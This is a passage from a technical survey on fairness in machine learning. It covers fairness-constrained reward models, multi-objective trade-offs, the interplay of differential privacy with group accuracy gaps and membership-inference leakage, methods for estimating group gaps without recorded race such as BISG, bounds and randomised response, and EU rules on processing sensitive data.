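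The method adds fairness by moving the thresholds apart, as in the derivation for the second lender. It sets the thresholds on one part of the data and measures the error and the gap on another, then adjusts λ until the gap reaches the required level. In most of the tests, the estimated limit was below the error of every competing method, as a lower limit on error should be.

Few datasets have soft labels, so developers would usually take them from a trained model. If that model gives a probability of 0.9 when the true probability is 0.7, the method counts an expected error of 0.1 instead of 0.3, and the limit looks better than any model could achieve. The researchers tried labels from a simple model on the Adult data and the limit still held, but that doesn't show how close it was to the true limit. It is best to read the two methods' results together. A firm whose model is close to Taufiq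 and colleagues' band but far from the theoretical limit might gain more from better data than from another search.

### Fairness limits in language models

The same mathematics can apply to part of language model training. Developers show people two responses to a prompt and ask which is better. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and the developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If the people choosing were prejudiced, the reward model can pass their prejudice on to the language model.

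*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) introduces FARO, which treats each comparison as a yes-or-no decision about whether the reward model gives the higher score to the response that people preferred. It then limits how much the average probability of a "yes" may differ between groups. Training alternates between improving the predictions and increasing the penalty for any limit that the model breaks, much like Agarwal and colleagues' method.

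Ten groups form 45 pairs, so FARO compares nine of the groups with a reference group instead. As in Agarwal and colleagues' method, two of the nine can differ from each other by up to twice the limit. The guarantee for new data also depends on the size of the smallest group.

Choi and colleagues tested three small language models on BBQ, the question set in which the right answer to an ambiguous question is "unknown". These are the results with demographic parity as the limit, with the bias score in percent:

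| Model | Bias before | Bias after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 14.7 | 6.8 | 63.9% | 63.2% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.9 | 9.2 | 42.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.4 | 9.1 | 59.0% | 59.2% |

Bias fell in all three with almost no loss of accuracy. The "before" scores come from the original language model rather than a reward model trained on the same comparisons without fairness limits, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training. The Gemma figures need particular caution because Choi and colleagues took the "before" scores from published results instead of running the test themselves.

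Their test on US employment data has a better comparison. An ordinary model had a gap of 0.037, group thresholds reduced it to 0.026, and FARO reduced it to 0.007 with slightly higher accuracy than either. Thresholds can normally close a gap almost completely, so it is odd that they left such a large one. They may have had a looser limit, in which case the comparison is weak evidence about which method is better.

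### Too many objectives, and who picks the model

Most of these methods balance accuracy against one fairness metric. A real project could easily have five objectives, such as accuracy, three group gaps and privacy. The frontier then stops narrowing the choice. If 100 models have unrelated scores on each objective, this is how many will be on the frontier on average:

| Objectives | Models on the frontier, out of 100 |
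|---|---|
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 14 |
| 4 | 28 |
| 5 | 44 |

Real objectives are related, so the numbers will differ, but the trend is similar unless the objectives mostly agree. With five objectives, the frontier in this example still contains nearly half of the models and has too many dimensions to plot on a page.

The practical approach is to turn most objectives into limits and search over the two or three that remain. A hospital might require a model to find at least 80 percent of cancers in every group and meet a fixed privacy standard, then weigh accuracy against the gap in false alarms between groups. The hospital then has to choose and justify each limit before it sees which models pass.

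People may not know what balance of accuracy and fairness they want until they see what is possible. Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues give this as their main reason for learning the whole frontier in *Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech*. One classifier they discuss was 90.4 percent accurate on tweets by white authors and 84.5 percent on tweets by African American authors. It is easier to decide whether to give up half a point of overall accuracy to halve that difference when both models can be compared. Their method trains one network to produce the weights of another for any chosen balance between accuracy and fairness, so people can compare actual models before choosing.

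Setting limits before seeing the frontier makes it harder to choose a rule that favours a preferred model, but seeing the frontier first reduces the risk of setting a limit that is impossible to meet or needlessly worsens other objectives. A developer can get both benefits by drawing the frontier on one set of data, having the responsible people set the limits, and then testing the chosen model on data that nobody has seen. The optimisation methods don't determine who should set the limits.

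## Whether private training widens group gaps and fair training exposes personal data

A hospital that sets a privacy standard before it searches for models may also be deciding how well the model will work for small groups, because the noise that protects privacy can reduce accuracy most for those groups. Training for fairness can in turn weaken privacy, because a model trained to fit a small group more closely may memorise its members' data.

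### How private training works

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect the result. Let M be a training method that involves some randomness, D a dataset, and D′ the same dataset with one record changed. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S) + δ

ε is the privacy budget, and δ is a small allowance, such as one in a million, for cases where the e^ε bound fails. Privacy is "pure" when δ is zero. Budgets add up, so a developer who trains two models on the same data with budgets of 1 and 2 can promise only a total budget of 3.

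For neural networks, the standard method is DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent). A person's gradient describes how the model's error on their record changes with each parameter, and training moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the error. DP-SGD works like this:

1. Draw a random batch of people and calculate each person's gradient separately.
2. Clip the gradients, which means shortening any that exceed a fixed length.
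3. Add up the clipped gradients, and add random noise in proportion to the clipping length.
4. Divide by the size of the batch and update the parameters.
5. Add the privacy cost of this step to a running total, and stop when the total reaches the budget.

Clipping caps how much any one person can contribute, so the developer knows how much noise will hide that contribution. Both clipping and noise can harm some groups more than others. Suppose a batch has 98 people from group A and 2 from group B, and the two groups' gradients affect different parameters. The model already fits group A fairly well, so that group's gradients are short, but it fits group B badly, so group B's gradients are long.

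| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People in the batch | 98 | 2 |
| Length of each gradient | 1 | 10 |
| Total before clipping | 98 | 20 |
| Total after clipping to length 1 | 98 | 2 |
| Typical noise | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Noise as a share of the clipped total | 0.8% | 40% |

Noise partly averages out over time. After 100 identical steps, the noise would be 4 percent of group B's total. But clipping has also made learning about group B ten times slower, and every extra step uses some of the privacy budget.

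### The case for a conflict

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They cut the training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits at about 6,000 each. Ordinary training reached 97 percent accuracy on the 8s and 99 percent on the 2s. Either clipping gradients or adding noise lowered accuracy on the 8s to 93 percent. Doing both, at ε = 6.23, lowered it to 77 percent, while accuracy on the 2s was 98 percent.

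Tuning helped only a little. Larger batches narrowed the gap but used more of the privacy budget, and longer training didn't close it. The gap was at least 20 points at every budget tested, compared with less than 3 without private training.

Private models also lost more accuracy on darker-skinned faces and on tweets in African-American English, each of which made up less than 2 percent of the training data. Group size was not the only factor, since a private model that classified photographs by species still did well on reptiles, a fairly rare class. Giving the small group more weight to reduce this loss doesn't combine easily with DP-SGD, because a record with extra weight can affect the model by more than the clipping length allows.

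*On the compatibility of privacy and fairness* (Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues, 2019) proves that no training method can satisfy both pure differential privacy and exact equal opportunity while producing a model more accurate than one that gives everyone the same answer.

A small example shows why. A lender's data contain ten creditworthy people in each group, and a candidate model approves eight of the ten in each. The model satisfies equal opportunity exactly, so the training method may choose it. If one of the approved people in group B is replaced with a creditworthy person whom the model would decline, the true positive rate in group B falls to 0.7, and a method that is always exactly fair must never choose this model for the new data. Because e^ε × 0 is 0, pure privacy does not allow a model to be possible on one dataset and impossible on its neighbour. *Improving Fairness and Privacy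 in Selection Problems* (2020) gives this zero probability as the reason for the negative result. It also describes a different task, selecting from a pool of applicants, where privacy and perfect fairness can coexist.

*Trade-offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) proves that the impossibility remains for any finite ε even when a small gap is allowed, if the method must *always* stay within that gap. Changing one record after another will eventually produce a dataset on which the chosen model has a huge gap. Each change can divide the method's chance of choosing that model by at most e^ε, so the chance never reaches zero, and the method will sometimes choose an unfair model.

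Useful accuracy is possible if the developer accepts a small chance, δ, that the privacy guarantee fails. In *Differentially Private Fair Learning*, Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues (2018) designed two methods that combine equalised odds with differential privacy. *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021) points out that these methods don't contradict the theorem, because they allow δ to be above zero. One method needs each person's group for every decision. The other, a private version of Agarwal and colleagues' method, needs it only during training. Jagielski and colleagues found that the trade-offs can be milder when the model may use group membership in its decisions. However, both methods keep only a person's protected attribute private, not the rest of the record.

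The theorem is therefore weak evidence about a bank that would accept a gap of two points in nearly every training run. Exact fairness is a very demanding condition even without privacy. *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021) proves that, for some populations, exact equal opportunity alone rules out useful accuracy. And if a developer will give up some overall accuracy, good fairness is possible even under strict privacy, as Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022) found in *How unfair is private learning?*

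### When the effect is small or reversed

Mangold, Perrot and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification*, proved a limit on how far private training can change a group gap. Two models with nearly the same parameters disagree only about people close to the decision boundary, so their group gaps must be similar too. The limit shrinks roughly in proportion to

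√*p* / *n*

where *p* is the number of parameters and *n* the number of training records. Ten times as many records make the limit ten times tighter. It is also tighter when the ordinary model is confident about people in every group, because noise then changes fewer decisions.

The proof applies to strongly convex training, such as logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters, but not to the network that misread the 8s, which had 431,000 parameters and only 500 examples of the rare digit. The risk that private training widens group gaps is a much smaller concern for a bank with a simple model and a million customers than for a hospital with a deep network and few cases of a rare disease.

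Evidence from the Adult census data is mixed. Watson (2026), in *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI*, reproduces these results from Pannekoek and Spigler, who used a very strict budget of ε = 0.1:

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Selection rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Ordinary | 84.1% | 0.131 |
| Neural network | Fair | 79.3% | 0.057 |
| Neural network | Private | 84.0% | 0.136 |
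| Neural network | Private and fair | 83.0% | 0.048 |
| Logistic regression | Ordinary | 83.8% | 0.158 |
| Logistic regression | Fair | 77.4% | 0.010 |
| Logistic regression | Private | 62.6% | 0.088 |
| Logistic regression | Private and fair | 74.9% | 0.003 |

Watson concludes that privacy made models less fair and that combining it with fairness reduced accuracy the most. The neural network results support neither claim. Privacy widened the gap by only 0.005, well within the variation between runs, and the private and fair network was more accurate than the one that was only fair.

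Logistic regression did worse. The private and fair version did no better than a model that predicts a low income for everyone. Such a model has no gap between groups, and it is right about 75 percent of the time because about three-quarters of the people in the Adult data earn less than $50,000.

Can privacy make a model fairer? Nichani, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?*, argue that the answer depends on the data. They add noise to everyone's features, train a separate classifier for each group, and study how well the best possible classifier can still tell positive cases from negative ones. In their simplest examples, each person has a single feature, which follows a bell curve around one average for positives and another for negatives. Noise widens the curves, so they overlap more. The numbers in their three examples imply these error rates before and after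 adding noise with a variance of 1:

| Example | Errors in group A | Errors in group B | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% → 0.08% | 0.1% → 7.4% | 0.1 → 7.3 |
| 2 | 18.0% → 19.2% | 0.0% → 12.2% | 18.0 → 7.0 |
| 3 | 0.1% → 1.8% | 20.2% → 33.4% | 20.2 → 31.6 |

Nichani and colleagues present the first example as a case where privacy hurts fairness and the other two as cases where it can help. But the gap in Example 2 narrows through levelling down, because the classifier was almost perfect for group B and starts making errors there. They also found, however, that noise sometimes allowed better fairness at the same accuracy. In Example 3, the improvement depends on their metric, which works more like a ratio than a difference. Errors in group B go from more than 300 times as common as in group A to about 18 times as common, yet the difference between the two error rates grows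 by 11 percentage points. Whether privacy helps or hurts fairness therefore depends on the metric as well as the data.

Gaps on real data also move in different directions. Sanchez, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRPLAI*, trained private models on five datasets with ε set to 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 10, and averaged ten runs at each level:

| Dataset | Selection rate gap as ε rises from 0.1 to 10 | Accuracy over the same range |
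|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Falls from 0.24 to 0.07 | Rises from 0.81 to 0.86 |
| Student performance | Falls from 0.10 to 0.02 | Peaks at 0.68 when ε = 1, then falls to 0.49 |
| Adult | Stays between 0.16 and 0.22 | Rises from 0.54 to 0.68 |
| Diabetes survey | Stays low | Rises from 0.62 to 0.71 |
| AIDS drug trial | Goes up and down | Rises from 0.50 to 0.69 |

Stronger privacy was associated with a much larger gap on COMPAS and the student data, and had no consistent effect on Adult or the AIDS trial. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's summary, which says that disparities shrank on average as privacy strengthened. The accuracy figures also need caution, because those for Adult are all below the 75 percent that always giving the same answer would achieve, while another table in the paper gives 82 percent at ε = 1. The results are good evidence that a developer can't assume whether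 stronger privacy will widen or narrow the gap, but they don't reliably show the size of the effect.

### How fair training can expose people

Researchers measure leakage by how often membership inference attacks correctly identify whether a record was in the training data. Models tend to make smaller errors on records they were trained on, so a simple attack classifies a record as training data whenever the model's error on it is below a cut-off. Tests use equal numbers of training records and other records, so random guessing succeeds 50 percent of the time.

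Differential privacy limits this success rate. With δ = 0, the maximum is e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is 52 percent at ε = 0.1, 73 percent at ε = 1 and over 99.9 percent at ε = 8. Experiments often use an ε of 8 or 10, which guarantees very little protection against this attack, although actual attacks on such models usually fall far short of the maximum.

Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, compared attacks on ordinary and fair models, using a separate cut-off for each combination of group and true outcome. One of their tests used 2,500 artificial records, half of them for training. The smallest subgroup, minority members with a negative outcome, had only about 25 training records. These are the neural network's results for that subgroup:

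| Training | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.2% | 39.1% | 63.9% |
| Fairness limit during training | 80.1% | 49.2% | 68.8% |
| Decisions adjusted after training | 48.4% | 41.0% | 55.0% |

The fairness constraint from Agarwal and colleagues' method raised accuracy by 28 points on the training data but only 10 on new data. Much of the improvement was memorisation, which also makes people easier to recognise. For one record, the attack's success rate rose from 63 to 93 percent.

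Adjusting decisions afterwards reduced leakage, but it equalised error rates mostly by cutting accuracy on the majority group's negative cases from 85 to 48 percent. Leakage also depended on the fairness metric. An equal opportunity constraint left this subgroup's leakage almost unchanged, because that metric covers only positive cases.

When Chang and Shokri made a decision tree fair by race on real law school records, attack success for the subgroup with the lowest accuracy rose from 71 to 82 percent. The model's accuracy on new people in that subgroup rose only from 10.8 to 11.8 percent. The subgroup was white students with a negative outcome, who made up less than 3 percent of the data. Fair training can therefore reduce privacy for people outside disadvantaged minorities while barely improving the model's accuracy for them.

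*When Fairness Meets Privacy* (2023) reports that, in tests on six datasets and more than 160 models, fair models were unexpectedly resistant to existing attacks. But leakage became substantial when the attacker could compare a fair model's outputs with those of the original, unfair one. A company that releases a fairer version of its model should therefore consider whether people can still query the old one.

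### Measuring leakage more carefully

Applying one cut-off to many people can understate the risk to those who are unusually easy to recognise. In *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) set a cut-off for each record by training models with and without that record. Training 400 models separately for each of 600 records would take 240,000 models. They use the same 400 models for all the records by including or excluding each record at random in every model.

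They rescale attack success so that random guessing scores 0 and certainty scores 100, then subtract the score of the least exposed group from that of the most exposed. These are the results with ε = 10 for the private models:

| Dataset | Leakage gap, ordinary | Leakage gap, DP-SGD | Leakage gap, clipping by group | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, DP-SGD | Accuracy, clipping by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
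| MNIST | 4.92 | 3.54 | 2.92 | 95.9% | 94.5% | 92.6% |
| Adult | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 85.0% | 84.9% | 84.9% |
| Law school | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 89.8% | 89.7% | 89.6% |
| UTKFace | 1.75 | 1.19 | 0.74 | 85.9% | 86.8% | 84.6% |

DP-SGD narrowed the leakage gap on every dataset, but the choice of attack can reverse this conclusion. On MNIST, where the "groups" are digits, the gap appeared to widen slightly, from 2.45 to 2.63, under a simpler attack that used one cut-off for everyone.

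Yang and colleagues' own method, clipping by group, clips a group's gradients more tightly the more the group contributes to each update. Groups with large gradients leak the most, but they can also lose the most accuracy from clipping, as happened with the 8s. Protecting them better could therefore make the model less accurate for them. Yang and colleagues report that clipping by group did not worsen group gaps in decisions or accuracy, though it lowered overall accuracy by about two points on the two image datasets. On Adult, the original leakage gap was less than half a point, so there was little gap to reduce.

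*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test so far, covering five fairness methods, three attacks, several kinds of model, six real datasets and an artificial one. The fairness methods sometimes increased leakage and sometimes reduced it. Agarwal and colleagues' method generally reduced it for random forests but did poorly with single decision trees and neural networks, the two kinds of model that Chang and Shokri had tested. Overall accuracy changed by no more than 3 points, but subgroup accuracy changed by up to 33 points.

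Small subgroups leaked more with every method the researchers used. Suleymanov and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, one person's effect on the model is proportional to 1 / *n*, where *n* is the size of their subgroup. Removing one of 20 people takes away 5 percent of what the model can learn about that subgroup, compared with 0.05 percent for one of 2,000.

Private training brought attack success close to 50 percent for nearly every subgroup, but the effect on accuracy was very uneven. These are the changes in percentage points when a private random forest replaced an ordinary one, with no fairness method:

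| Dataset | Disadvantaged group, unfavourable outcome | Advantaged group, unfavourable outcome | Disadvantaged group, favourable outcome | Advantaged group, favourable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing (age) | +4.1 | +1.6 | −39.7 | −35.0 |
| COMPAS (race) | +12.8 | +13.9 | −29.9 | −36.7 |
| Medical spending survey (race) | +2.3 | +5.2 | −25.4 | −33.1 |
| Artificial data | −25.5 | −0.8 | +2.0 | +1.6 |

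On the three real datasets, the private forest moved towards predicting the unfavourable outcome for everyone. This can close group gaps, but it does not help people who deserve the favourable outcome. Suleymanov and colleagues found that many fairness metrics improved under privacy, often because accuracy had collapsed in both groups. On the artificial data, the smallest subgroup lost 25 points of accuracy, and its members were still recognisable.

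### Searching for accuracy, fairness and privacy together

To balance accuracy, fairness and privacy, a developer needs models that differ in privacy as well as fairness. Sanchez and colleagues train models at each combination of privacy budget and fairness limit. Stakeholders name a fairness metric, the largest gap they would accept, a privacy budget and a minimum accuracy. The software discards every model that misses a requirement and picks the most accurate of the rest.

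To make this possible for people who don't work with ε, FAIRPLAI translates words into numbers. For instance, "strict" fairness means a gap of at most 0.03, and "strong" privacy means a budget between 0.5 and 1. At ε = 1, the chosen models met every target on three of the five datasets. On the student data, the gap was 0.06 against a target of 0.05, and on the diabetes data both the gap and the accuracy missed their targets.

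Searching for the right settings also uses privacy budget. Training one model at each of FAIRPLAI's five budgets uses a total of 16.6, even if the developer deploys only the model with ε = 1. More refined accounting can reduce that total, but not to the budget of a single model. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov acknowledge that they left repeated runs out of their ε. Choosing the settings on public or artificial data first would avoid much of this privacy loss.

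Another approach puts all three goals into one training objective. Ekanayake, Naghizade and Chan (2026), in *Balancing Fairness, Privacy, and Accuracy*, minimise

α × prediction error + β × leakage + γ × group gap

where the three weights add up to 1 and a search on held-out data sets them. "Leakage" here measures how easily another network can guess a person's protected attribute from a transformed version of their data. A model could hide everyone's sex in this way and still reveal whose records it trained on, so its frontier is not comparable with one drawn over ε.

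Some earlier methods use differential privacy. Ekanayake and colleagues describe two, FairDP-SGD and FairPATE, whose accuracy was competitive at moderate privacy budgets but fell steeply below ε = 2. A third, PFairDP, tunes its fairness and privacy modules with a multi-objective search. On two datasets, this search produced trade-off frontiers with a higher hypervolume than grid or random search did.

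### What a developer has to record

A plot of overall accuracy, one group gap and ε would miss most of the problems described above. The value of ε is the same for everyone, so it can't show who is most exposed. A developer should record these figures for each combination of group and true outcome:

| Figure | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Number of training records | Subgroups at most risk from noise and memorisation |
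| Accuracy of the ordinary model, and average accuracy of several private ones | Accuracy lost to privacy |
| Accuracy on training data and on new data | Memorisation |
| Attack success before and after each fairness method | Leakage caused by that method |

*Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2024) turns the second row into a metric, using a definition from Esipova and colleagues. Each group's accuracy loss is the ordinary model's accuracy minus the private models' average accuracy, and the metric compares these losses across groups. In the MNIST experiment, private training lowered accuracy by 20 points on the 8s and 1 point on the 2s, a difference of 19 points.

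Splitting a group by outcome can reveal losses of accuracy that the group's average hides. In the bank data, the private forest's accuracy fell by only about 3 points for older customers as a whole, but by 35 points for the roughly one in eight of them who had the favourable outcome.

Small subgroups also make the leakage figures uncertain. In a single test with 25 members and 25 non-members, an attack success rate of 60 percent has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the developer needs to repeat the training and the attack many times.

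Publishing the figures can also expose people, and adding noise to protect them makes the figures less accurate for small groups. By Watson's formula, a private count at ε = 0.1 has a typical error of about 14 people. That changes the selection rate by 0.14 percentage points for a group of 10,000 and by 14 points for a group of 100. All of these figures also require knowing each person's group, which is personal data that many developers don't have.

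## Whether group gaps can be measured without recording who belongs to which group

Calculating a group gap requires knowing each person's group, and many organisations don't have that information. US lenders generally may not ask applicants for credit cards, car loans or student loans about their race, except in a voluntary question used only to check compliance. Health insurers lack this information for most of their members, partly because people fear that revealing it will lead to discrimination. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* that LinkedIn's voluntary survey on race and ethnicity has answers from only about 6 percent of its US members. People who answer may also differ from those who don't. When LinkedIn tried to correct for this statistically, the estimates gave the right direction of bias but did not reliably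 give its size.

### Why leaving the attribute out doesn't close the gap

A model can discriminate by race even if race is not one of its inputs. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an example. A rich neighbourhood has 70 applicants from racial group A and 30 from group B, and a poor one has 30 from A and 70 from B. The lender looks only at income and approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so it approves 70 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B.

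*Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) shows that ignoring the attribute can even make a lender and both groups of borrowers worse off. Suppose the lender needs a 60 percent chance of repayment to break even. Among applicants who recently changed jobs, 80 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B would repay, and among the rest the figures are reversed. If the groups are the same size and equally likely to have changed jobs, a lender that doesn't know an applicant's group sees a 50 percent chance for everyone and lends to nobody. If it knew each applicant's group, it could lend profitably to half of all applicants, some from each group.

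### Guessing from surname and address

In the US, the usual substitute for recorded race is an estimate called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used it to support a $98 million case against the car lender Ally Bank in 2013. BISG combines two sets of census figures:

P(group | surname, area) = P(group | surname) × P(area | group) / (sum of the same product over all groups)

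Suppose 40 percent of people with a certain surname are black and 60 percent are white. One of them lives in an area that is home to 3 in every 10,000 black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.4 × 0.0003 = 0.00012 for black and 0.6 × 0.0001 = 0.00006 for white. The probability that this person is black is therefore 0.00012 / (0.00012 + 0.00006), or 67 percent.

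The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname and address are unrelated. This assumption fails when relatives live near each other. A bigger problem arises when an auditor uses the probabilities to calculate a gap.

One method labels each person with their most likely group. In Chen and colleagues' example, which infers group from neighbourhood alone, everyone in the rich area gets the label A and everyone in the poor area gets B. The lender then appears to approve all of group A and none of group B. Another method uses the probabilities as weights, so each person in the rich area counts as 0.7 of a person in A and 0.3 of a person in B.

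| Lending policy | True gap | Gap with one label per person | Gap with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income only | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Favours group B by ten points within each area | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Favours group A by ten points within each area | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.22 |

The first two policies come from Chen and colleagues, and the third is the second with the two groups' approval rates swapped. Labels exaggerate the gap under all three policies, because they count the approved members of group B as A and the rejected members of group A as B. Weights give the exact gap under the first policy, but this method relies on neighbours having the same chance of approval whatever their group. If the lender favours members of group A over their neighbours in group B, the weights understate the gap and so miss part of the discrimination an auditor most wants to find.

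Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, a rare case where lenders had recorded race. When they estimated race from the applicant's neighbourhood alone, labels overstated the gaps between white applicants and black or Hispanic ones, while weights understated them. Raising the probability required to assign a label from 50 to 90 percent increased the share of applicants without one from 6.5 to 63 percent and made the overstatement worse.

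Weighting people by their probability of belonging to each group gives the right selection gap if those probabilities are based on every input the model uses, because the model makes the same decision for people with the same inputs. But estimating these probabilities requires a second dataset that records all those inputs as well as people's groups. The census, for example, isn't enough for a model that uses credit scores, because it doesn't include them.

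Auditors often put estimated race into a regression to control for other factors, but errors in the estimates can distort the price gap they measure. Suppose 20 percent of the people labelled black are white, and 10 percent of those labelled white are black. If these errors are unrelated to the price people pay, a true price gap of $100 shrinks to $70, because each labelled group contains some of the other. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) prove a general version of this in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*. They also linked self-reported race from North Carolina voter records to car insurance premiums by postcode. In that data, the errors varied with an area's racial make-up and wealth, so the estimated gap could be too large or too small. The problem extends beyond lending, since draft rules in Colorado and guidance in New York both contemplate insurers testing for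 discrimination with inferred race.

### A range instead of a number

A lender has one dataset with loan decisions and addresses, and the census has another with races and addresses. No record shows a person's race and loan decision together, so many different gaps between racial groups fit both datasets equally well. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) argue in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* that any single estimate of the gap from such data is spurious, and they calculate the whole range of gaps that fit.

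Suppose a lender has 100 applicants, 60 from group A and 40 from group B, and approves 70. If *n* people apply, *b* of them from group B, and the lender approves *y*, then

max(0, *b* + *y* − *n*) ≤ number approved from group B ≤ min(*b*, *y*)

Here the lender approved between 10 and 40 people from group B. At one extreme it approved a quarter of group B and all of group A, and at the other it approved all of group B and half of group A. The gap in approval rates (A minus B) could therefore be anything from −0.50 to 0.75, so the auditor learns almost nothing about its size or direction.

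Now suppose the auditor also knows where people live, and the two areas are highly segregated:

| Area | Group A | Group B | Approved | Approved from group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 57 | 3 | 48 of 60 | 0 to 3 |
| South | 3 | 37 | 22 of 40 | 19 to 22 |

The lender approved between 19 and 25 people from group B, or 48 to 63 percent, and between 75 and 85 percent of group A. The gap in approval rates must therefore be between 13 and 38 percentage points. The auditor doesn't know its exact size, but can be certain that group A has the higher approval rate.

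Real proxies are usually much weaker. Kallus and colleagues tested their method on 14,903 mortgage applications, using county, income or both to stand in for race. Every range contained the true gap, but all were wide and included zero. Adding income to county barely helped. In a second test, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, genetic data predicted race so well that the ranges were narrow. Narrowing the mortgage ranges would require a better proxy, a stronger assumption or asking people their race. More applicants would not help, because the uncertainty comes from being unable to link the datasets.

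### Asking people without learning their answers

Randomised response is an old survey technique that lets people answer a sensitive question without revealing their true answer. For a question with six categories, software keeps each person's true answer with probability *p* and changes it to each of the other five with probability *q*. In LinkedIn's version, *p* is e^ε / (e^ε + 5) and *q* is 1 / (e^ε + 5), where ε is the privacy budget. At ε = 1.6, *p* is about 0.5 and *q* about 0.1.

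A category then collects half of its true members and a tenth of everyone else:

observed share = *p* × true share + *q* × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (observed share − *q*) / (*p* − *q*)

Suppose 10,000 people apply for a loan, and 1,480 of the recorded answers are "black". The observed share is 0.148, so the true share is (0.148 − 0.1) / 0.4 = 0.12, or 1,200 people. Of the 6,000 people the lender approved, 840 have the recorded answer "black", a share of 0.14. The same correction gives a true share of 0.10, or 600 people. The lender therefore approved about 600 of 1,200 black applicants, or 50 percent, compared with 61 percent of everyone else. Without the correction, the figures would be 57 and 61 percent, and the gap would appear to be 4 percentage points instead of 11.

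Only about 600 of the 1,480 people recorded as black are actually black, so a leaked record would be weak evidence of anyone's race. The drawback is that the estimate of 1,200 black applicants is noisy, with a margin of error of about 160 either way. With only 100 applicants in total, the estimate would be 12, plus or minus 16, which is too imprecise to be useful.

Privacy also depends on who adds the noise. LinkedIn holds its members' true survey answers and randomises them before each analysis. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), an earlier account of the system, says this helps stop the company's own testers from working out someone's race by comparing many results. To protect people from the company as well, a survey would have to randomise each answer on the person's own phone.

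### Calculating a gap from encrypted data

Secure computation lets two parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing each other the data. LinkedIn splits the work between its responsible AI team, which has the race estimates, and the product team whose model they are testing:

1. Each team encrypts its list of member identifiers, and then encrypts the other team's list too. The order of encryption makes no difference, so the teams can match members without seeing who they are.
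2. The product team encrypts the model's results and sends them over.
3. The responsible AI team multiplies each encrypted result by that member's race probability and adds up the products, without decrypting anything.
4. The product team decrypts only the totals, and the system deletes all the data on individual members.

Suppose three members have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 of being black, and the model recommends the first and the third. The probabilities add up to 0.8 for the recommended members and 1.0 for all three, so the estimated recommendation rate for black members is 80 percent. A real test must include a minimum number of people. Otherwise someone could run it twice, once without a particular member, and learn about that member by subtraction.

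LinkedIn has used this system to test two of its ranking models, so it works at the scale of a large company. Encryption protects the data but doesn't make them more accurate. The race probabilities come mainly from surnames and locations, and partly from the 6 percent who answered the survey, so the totals can have the same errors that Chen and colleagues found.

Airbnb, the home rental platform, wanted to know whether hosts turn down guests of some races more often. Its early research found BISG too inaccurate for this, so it uses an outside organisation instead. *Measuring Discrepancies in Airbnb Guest Acceptance Rates Using Anonymized Demographic Data* (2022) explains that Airbnb sends this research partner first names paired with profile photos, and people there, not software, record the race they perceive. Perceived race suits this question because a host who discriminates also reacts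 to a name and a photo. It would be less suitable for testing a credit model that doesn't use photos.

Airbnb makes the data k-anonymous before analysing the results, so that each record shares its potentially identifying details with at least *k* − 1 others. This makes the data less precise, and *Measuring Data Quality for Project Lighthouse* (2025) describes how the company measures the loss of quality. Meta, which measures fairness in who sees adverts, also relies on outside organisations. It uses BISG and adds noise to the final totals, whereas LinkedIn adds noise to the survey answers at the start. Osoba and colleagues think LinkedIn's approach protects privacy better, but they acknowledge that adding noise to individual records generally makes the results less useful.

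### What EU law has allowed since July 2026

EU data protection law treats ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation as special categories of data, which organisations may process only on narrow grounds. Sex and age are not special categories, so gaps by sex or age are legally easier to measure.

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act created an exception for detecting and correcting bias, but only for providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. That article no longer exists. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which the Official Journal of the European Union published on 24 July 2026 and which took effect three days later, moved its conditions to a new Article 4a. All six must hold:

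| Condition | What it means for a developer |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't do the job | Consider these first |
| Limits on re-use and state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation | Replace names with codes, and keep the data out of other projects |
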